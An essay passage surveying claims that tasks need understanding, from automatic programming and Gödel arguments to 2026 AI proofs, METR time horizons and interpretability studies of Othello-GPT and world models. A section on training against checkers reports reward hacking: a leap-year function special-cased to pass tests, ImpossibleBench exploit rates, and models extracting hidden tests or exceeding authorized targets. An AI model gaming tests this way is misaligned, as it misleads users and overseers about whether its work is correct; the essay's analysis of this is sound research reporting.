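In the 1980s, "automatic programming" meant a system that would turn a request from someone who couldn't program into working software. David Barstow, a computer scientist at the oil-services company Schlumberger, argued in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984) that such a system would have to know about the user's field as well as about programming, because people describe what they want in the terms of their own work, vaguely and incompletely. An engineer who wants a program to interpret measurements from an oil well is unlikely to mention that a rock can't be more than 100% water.

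Charles Rich and Richard Waters of MIT made the point more generally in *Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects* (1988). Among the myths they described were that a system for ordinary users could work without knowledge of the users' domain, and that a list of requirements can be complete. If you ask for a program to handle a library's loans, you won't think to say that nobody can return a book before borrowing it. A programmer who has used a library will assume this, and may ask you what should happen when a borrower dies.

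This is close to Bar-Hillel's argument about the toy box, since the missing facts are ones nobody bothers to write down. It applies to vague requests. A programming contest problem states exactly what output each input should give, so a contestant needs much less of this knowledge.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The argument about mathematics is older and makes a stronger claim. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine could match a mathematician, because of a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier.

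Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check whether a given text is a proof. For any consistent system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a sentence G, ostensibly about numbers, that is true exactly when F doesn't prove it. If F did prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is a kind of arithmetic. That would refute G, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it never proves G, and G is therefore true.

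Lucas reasoned that any theorem-proving machine amounts to a formal system. A mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning to see that the system's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can't prove it. Lucas concluded that a mathematician can do something that any such machine can't.

The standard objection, made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that the reasoning only establishes that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To outdo the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody could tell this by inspecting a program as complicated as a brain. People misjudge even simple systems. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that looked self-evident until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

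The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to answer the objection in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that if all the methods mathematicians can rely on add up to some system F, then mathematicians, who believe their methods are sound, should accept that F is consistent and that its G is true. But F can't prove G, so Penrose concluded that no such F exists and that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. Most logicians were not persuaded, because a person can trust every one of these methods without knowing which F they add up to, and so may never be able to write down G.

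The objection seems right. But even if Penrose were right, his argument wouldn't identify any theorem that a machine can't prove from the axioms mathematicians normally use. Every theorem that follows from those axioms has a proof, and a program that checks every possible text in order of length will eventually reach it. In practice this is hopeless, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts that are only 100 symbols long. Machines seemed to lack a way of guessing which few steps were worth trying. The claim that finding proofs requires this kind of intuition is much like the one about Go, and it could be tested on machines.

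### Training against a checker

Large language models learned some programming from ordinary training because the web contains a lot of code. In 2021 OpenAI gave Codex, a model trained further on public code, 164 short programming problems, each with a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one passing solution for 70.2% of them.

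So the model could often produce a correct program but couldn't do it dependably. Developers dealt with this by using the tests themselves as a source of training, in a form of reinforcement learning. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure then works out

adjustment = reward − average reward for that problem

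Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Over a huge number of problems, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever tends to end in a pass, including long stretches of written reasoning in which it checks its work and abandons approaches that fail.

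If all eight attempts fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers couldn't simply copy AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play. A random game of Go still has a winner, but random characters almost never make a working program, so the practice has to start from a model that has already learned from human writing.

The simplest way to check a model's mathematics is to compare its final number with a known answer. Proofs need a proof checker, and the most widely used is Lean, a programming language. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, you write the numbers as 2m and 2n and give m + n as the number whose double is their sum. A small core program, the kernel, then confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) follows from the definitions and from results it has already accepted.

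Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with AlphaZero's method. A language model proposed steps, a search explored them, and every proof that Lean accepted became training material. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, though some took it days. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in English.

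### Software tasks that take a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability to program by how long the same tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task on which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR (2026) fits a curve to the model's results:

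probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures correspond to an h of 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6. That gives the model a 50% chance on a task that takes a person 12 hours and a 40% chance on one that takes 24. It has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person about 70 minutes.

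The horizon is an average, and success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks around that length and failed every time on another third.

The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from its predecessor's five, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

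METR added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

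### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI has progressed at least as fast in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In October 2026 OpenAI also published one internal model's results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many possibilities, and most of the others were general proofs. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

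The 372 problems covered most broad areas of mathematics, and 90 of them were among the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1 ÷ ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities as far as a million predicts about 78,627 primes. The true number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error in predicting the primes up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

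Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis by October. In that version, the error in estimating the number of primes up to n is at most roughly n^(7/8). For primes up to 10⁸⁰, the error is at most about 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ under the full hypothesis. Aaronson thinks the weaker result already had most of the consequences for number theory.

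Alpöge released the full proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several different checkers. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to make sure that it proves the right statement (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). A week after the news broke, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reported that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without altering a definition or exploiting a loophole in the software.

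### What the proofs explain

Some proofs show that a statement is true without giving much idea why. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. You can prove this with a few lines of algebra, showing that if the rule holds for one value of n, it holds for the next. Or you can draw a square of dots, in which each odd number forms an L-shaped layer around the square before it. Both proofs are valid, but most people feel they understand the fact only after seeing the dots.

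So far the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has given mathematicians little understanding. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson says mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he expects to take years.

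There may be a much shorter proof to find. *The AI Era of Mathematics* (Zhou, 2026) mentions a 940-page work that Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, publicised on the day of Alpöge's announcement. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggested that this work might be an earlier, human proof of the same result. On the other hand, some theorems may have no illuminating proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody has yet found a proof short enough to do by hand.

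The 372 results are easier to learn from because they come as papers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the papers' ideas, if and when they understood them. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the exposition in future releases.

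None of this affects the strict form of Lucas's or Penrose's argument. A proof that Lean accepts is by definition a proof within a formal system, and both men knew that machines could in principle find such proofs. Their broader conclusion, that mathematicians have an insight computers can't match, is much harder to defend when computers are settling the questions mathematicians most wanted to answer.

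The claim that finding deep proofs takes some kind of insight has held up better. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the 372 results took, on average, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A blind search through 10¹⁷⁰ texts would have taken vastly more, so the model must have been good at picking out promising steps, as AlphaGo's policy network was at picking out promising moves. You could reasonably call this insight, although the model's developers produced it by computation, which Penrose thought impossible.

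### A program that only passes its tests

Training against a checker has an obvious weakness, which is that the model learns to satisfy the checker. Suppose the task is to write a function that says whether a given year is a leap year, and there are three tests. The answer should be no for 2023, yes for 2024 and no for 2100. The correct rule is that a leap year is divisible by 4, unless it ends a century and isn't divisible by 400. But this also passes:

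```
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
```

The function gives the wrong answer for 2028 and for every other leap year except one. Programmers call this special-casing the tests, and it is a simple example of reward hacking. It gets a reward of 1 in training, as the correct rule does, so if the model happens to try it, training makes the model more likely to do something similar again.

Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* (2025) to measure how often models do this. They took ordinary programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by exploiting the tests instead of following the instructions. On one set of problems taken from real software projects, GPT-5 did so 76% of the time.

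Rates vary enormously with the task. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one group of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger group of software tasks. METR thought this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first group. (When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it said no.)

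Hiding the tests helps, but models have found ways around that too. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI has since reported progress on a related fault. In its tests with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

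It is much harder to get a wrong answer past a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas three tests can miss the year 2028. An error can still get through if the statement being proved is badly worded or the checker has a bug. Aaronson notes that Lean's kernel has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws. He saw no sign that this had happened with the Riemann hypothesis. When he wrote, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean proof and none that came with one.

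### Work that nobody can check automatically

You can state the Riemann hypothesis in one line, and any valid proof of it completes the task. Nobody can define "a useful experiment" or "a clear report" as precisely. People recognise them when they see them, but they don't always agree.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples of this kind of work from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while the best rating a year earlier was "clearly below the bar".

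The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. In the November round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard for an employee on any task. In the October round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

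The difference also appears in programming and research at the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from general benchmark scores to make METR-style estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for real work at Google. The exact ratios deserve some caution because the estimates are extrapolations, but OpenAI itself says its models do worse on jobs set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

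One explanation is that reinforcement learning has improved the skills that checkers can reward more than it has improved others. Another is that real work depends on things nobody has told the model. METR describes its original tasks as self-contained, well specified and "cleaner" than most paid work. A new contractor could do them without knowing anything about the company. An employee doing the same job would draw on past conversations, the team's habits and a good idea of what the boss will dislike.

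That second explanation is close to what Barstow, Rich and Waters argued. Their claim has held up fairly well, because only general language models can now write software from a casual request, and those models know a good deal about oil wells and libraries. But the tests on which models score highest are weak evidence for or against it, because whoever wrote the tasks had already worked out exactly what the user wanted, which is the part of the job that Rich and Waters thought needed knowledge of the user's world.

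## What the successful systems represent inside, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can record every number a neural network calculates, so they can look for a world model inside a system rather than infer one from its behaviour. If a network trained only to predict moves or words also learns how its domain is structured, it has acquired at least that kind of understanding without being explicitly trained to.

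### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so you can't tell who owns a square just from who played there.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or any indication that the squares form a grid, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't have managed this by memorising games, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first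 moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Othello-GPT is in much the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus, since it learns from messages about a world it never sees. To find out whether it had recovered any of that world, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. As Othello-GPT processes a game, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers at every move. The researchers collected these numbers for many positions and trained probes to predict from them whether a given square was black, white or empty. The simplest type, a linear probe, gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

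score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂ + b

The x's are the network's numbers. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b.

Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network with random parameters. A more complicated probe, itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

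As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the complicated probe might have computed the board itself from information that Othello-GPT supplied. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Suppose one of the network's numbers is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turn +1 means a black disc, and on White's turn it means a white one, so no fixed weight on that number can pick out black discs. But a linear probe can read "mine" directly from it. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), these probes were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards. A probe that only multiplies and adds could hardly have worked out all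 those flipped discs by itself.

### Why editing is better evidence than reading

Even a perfect probe establishes only a correlation. Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?* that a high score may reflect what anyone could predict from the network's input, and that a network may contain information it never uses.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells Kenneth Li's analogy for the next step. You and a friend play Othello near a window, calling out your moves, and a crow outside starts calling out legal moves too. On its perch you find seeds laid out like your board. The match could be a coincidence, but if you rearrange the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be using the seeds.

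Li and colleagues did the equivalent to Othello-GPT. They adjusted the network's activity partway through its calculation until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, then let the calculation continue. They compared the resulting predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting wrong moves and missing ones. There were 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, so the network wasn't relying on positions it had seen in training.

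Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT recovered the board and used it, which counts against the idea that a system trained on form alone can learn nothing about what the form describes. Deep Blue, by contrast, had a board only because its programmers supplied one. Bender and Koller could still reply that Othello-GPT has learned nothing about discs as physical objects, and that 64 squares are a much simpler world than the two islands with coconuts and bears in their thought experiment.

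### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask whether language models understand, yes or no. They start from the view that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three grades of it according to what a network connects:

| Grade | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | Represents the many appearances of one thing in a single way |
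| State of the world | Connects concepts into facts, and may update them as things change |
| Principled | Replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them |

Their example of the first grade comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model processed a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a mention of it in any of several languages. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

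Othello-GPT reaches the second grade because it tracks the board as it changes, though not consistently. Towards the end of a game it seems to depend less on the board and more on shortcuts, such as favouring edge squares because late moves often land there.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but warns that calling this a world model doesn't establish anything further. A system may reason well with an existing map and still be unable to make a new one. Beckmann and Queloz allow for this by borrowing a distinction from psychology between crystallised understanding, which is a procedure fixed by training, and fluid understanding, which is finding a new principle on the spot. They thought the evidence for fluid understanding was much weaker. Their grades of understanding don't cover consciousness, so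 Searle could accept all three and still deny that the machine understands anything.

### What AlphaZero knew about chess

Deep Blue won without being able to form concepts, an ability Eliot Hearst had thought necessary. But a program that taught itself chess might still acquire chess concepts.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts. AlphaZero was a good subject because it had never seen a human game and so couldn't have copied our ideas. They found many human concepts, including the "bishop pair", the advantage of still having both bishops. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that this concept was clearest in the middle and later layers, and only very late in training. That timing helps to answer Garg's worry. AlphaZero's input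 includes the position of every bishop, so a probe might partly compute the concept itself, but the input was the same throughout training and so can't explain why the concept became clearer.

These are still correlations, but interventions on another chess network, Leela, suggest that it looks ahead without being explicitly programmed to. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that it represents later moves in the solution to a chess puzzle. When they altered its activity for the squares where those moves would land, it became much less likely to choose the right first move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that preferences learned in training can override this look-ahead, so the network can represent the right move internally and still play a different one.

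Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people did not already have. They illustrated each concept with a set of chess positions and gave these to four of the world's top grandmasters, who did better on similar positions after studying AlphaZero's choices. Four players is a tiny sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But if the result holds up, AlphaZero's concepts are general enough for a person to learn and use, which would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised cases.

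All of this belongs mainly to the first of Beckmann and Queloz's grades.

### The taxi driver without a map

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they look. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

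They then trained language models on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Given new pairs of places, the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers tested for a map by comparing two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any next move that is legal after one route must be legal after the other. A perfect map would score 1 on this test; the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's directions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

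Finally, they introduced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones. The figures show how often the complete route was still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A person who knew the streets would find another way. The shortest-route model looks like a clear case of competence without the expected understanding.

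Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found that it had an accurate map all along. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity almost perfectly. When they changed the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to the destination, the model chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials. When they added random intersections instead, this worked only 8% of the time.

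The impossible streets arise because the model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, another can take over, and the model then picks a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that hardly ever occurred in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The model's mistakes were mostly failures to keep track of its location, rather than gaps in what it had learned about the city.

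In the same analysis, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-route model's activity, although the model did represent the general direction of the destination. The 2024 probes had done better on a similar model, so the exact figure depends on the method. The model that was best at finding short routes therefore had a much worse map than the other model.

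The 2024 tests found a similar pattern in Othello. A model trained on random games recognised when different openings led to the same board, while one trained on championship games mostly didn't. Random play and random walks expose a model to a wider range of situations than expert examples do, including many unusual ones. KataGo may have misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones for a related reason, since they rarely came up in its training games.

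### Kepler or Newton?

Kepler could predict where a planet would go by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton explained the ellipse with a law that also covers falling apples and the tides. The force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could make the same step. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. They reasoned that if the network had learned Newton's law, a few examples should be enough for it to predict the rest correctly.

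It did poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula to describe its answers, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law after similar training.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network began with no information about which intervals were neighbours, and its map of space was still blurry after training, so it had no good way to calculate r.

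Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise to make it more robust. When the network could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only the last two, probes recovered the force better than the dimensions. Two positions are enough to give a planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's method needs, but too few to fit an ellipse well.

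These simulations were simpler, with a single planet and a fixed sun, and the researchers used probes without interventions. Even so, the results suggest that the original failure was not a limit on what such networks can learn. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted more accurately than the Newtonian one, so training that rewards only accuracy would favour Kepler's method over Newton's law unless someone shortened the network's memory.

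Liu and colleagues count only the Newtonian network as having real scientific understanding. On Beckmann and Queloz's scale, the network that uses ellipses arguably reaches the third grade too, since an ellipse also sums up many separate positions in one rule. The difference between the networks would matter on a new problem, such as a spacecraft firing its engine, where the law of gravity still applies but the old ellipse does not.

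### Two ways to add

Beckmann and Queloz's clearest case of principled understanding is a tiny network that learned clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 is 13, because you subtract 113 from 126. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on part of the addition table. It soon memorised those sums but got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.

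The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, and to add two numbers by combining their rotations. It gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score, which amounts to adding up

cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) ÷ 113)

for five different values of k. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, the angle is always a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, the highest possible value. The wrong answer 12 gets 0.998 when k is 1, which is dangerously close, but only 0.44 when k is 20. The wrong answer 30 does the opposite, with 0.998 when k is 20 and 0.59 when k is 1. (These values of k are just for illustration.) Only the right answer scores 1 every time.

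Training penalised large parameters, so a compact method incurred a smaller penalty than a memorised table. Switching off different parts of the network confirmed that the rotation method was producing the answers.

Large language models do ordinary addition less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that these models use a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each favour some answers. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates a total near 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5, and the two together produce 95.

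Each of these rules captures something true about addition, so using them is more than memorisation. But these partial rules don't extend to longer numbers as easily as carrying does, which lets a child add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small model's internal representation of sums can improve while its accuracy still collapses on numbers with more digits than it saw in training. The test is a little harsh, because the model also has to represent longer numbers than it is used to. On the three-grade scale, the language models have useful parts of a principle rather than a complete one like the clock network's.

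### Which mechanism produced the answer?

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms running at once, some sophisticated and others little better than Block's lookup table. This makes it risky to infer much from finding a sophisticated one. For example, researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. But other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements sound and can outweigh it, so the model may reject a valid argument because its premises are implausible.

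People also take shortcuts and reject valid arguments with silly premises. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and override shortcuts, and that we try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. That seems true of scientists at their best, but it is less clear how far it distinguishes the average person from the average language model.

Most of the best evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task, where researchers already knew what to look for. Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they already know, such as the bishop pair in chess. Schut and colleagues found a way around this limit in chess, but doing so is much harder in a general-purpose language model.

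Researchers can find particular concepts and procedures inside a leading model, but they can't yet list everything that contributes when it translates a novel or proves a theorem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's shift to an approach based on testable tasks that bear on the safety of today's models.

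## How strong the pattern is

Researchers can't yet list everything a leading model uses when it does a task. So people who wonder whether some new task requires understanding often argue from the track record instead. These are the main claims:

| Task | Who made the claim | Understanding supposedly needed | What did the task | How general it is | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | General intelligence | Deep Blue, 1997 | Plays only chess | Couldn't reason about the rules |
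| Go | New York Times, 1997 | Intuitive pattern recognition, close to real intelligence | AlphaGo, 2016 | Plays only Go | A similar program, KataGo, misjudges rings of stones |
| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Ordinary facts about the world | Language models, by 2025 | General | Less common languages, gender |
| Essays | Universities, by setting them | Knowledge of the subject and the ability to use it | GPT-4, 2023 | General | Models misapply concepts they can define |
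| Conversation | Bender and Koller, 2020 | A link between words and the world | GPT-4.5, 2025 | General | Needed a person to give it a character |
| Programming | Barstow, 1984; Rich and Waters, 1988 | Knowledge of the user's field | Language models, by 2026 | General | Cheating on tests, vague requests |
| Proof | Lucas, 1961; Penrose, 1989 | Insight that no computation can supply | Language models with proof checkers, 2026 | General | Some proofs that nobody can follow |

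Machines now do every task in the table, so anyone who predicted that they never would was wrong. The claims about what the tasks require have been more accurate, though not for chess and Go. Programs that could do nothing else mastered those games, so neither needed general intelligence. Language models did the other five tasks, and in translation, essays and programming they seem to have gained, along with the competence, the knowledge people said was required, though unevenly.

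This split has a fairly simple explanation. A program can get good at chess or Go by searching or practising on its own, but for the other five tasks developers had to start from human writing, which covers nearly every subject.

The five general cases are weaker evidence than they look, because one kind of system did them all, so they aren't independent trials. And once companies had general models, hardly anyone had a reason to build a program that could only write essays, so the lack of one doesn't prove that it's impossible.

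"Narrow" and "general" are also matters of degree. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that it makes no sense to ask a finished Go program to play chess, but the learning procedure behind it can also learn chess. That procedure couldn't learn to invent rockets, because it needs a game it can play against itself.

### The claims nobody remembers

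A claim that a task requires understanding usually becomes famous by failing. Suppose people have made 100 such claims and machines have refuted 20 of them. If we remember 90% of the refuted claims and 5% of the others, we remember 18 failures and 4 survivors. The failure rate is 20%, but it looks like 82%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

Household robotics is a good place to look for tasks that do require the understanding people assumed they would. In a well-known test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker. People propose this as a test of general intelligence, which implies that nothing narrower could pass.

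No narrow machine is a counterexample to that claim. Robot vacuum cleaners only clean floors, and factory robots mostly rely on people to put everything in the right place. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people underestimate how hard such tasks are because they do them without conscious effort.

But the claim may have survived for reasons unrelated to understanding. Alexander notes that robot bodies weren't very good when he wrote his post, and that people learn from far less practice than machines do. If coffee-making is hard because robots have clumsy hands and too little training data, better hands and more data might be enough. Nobody has managed to test the claim, so its survival is weaker evidence than a passed test would be.

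### What the experts expected

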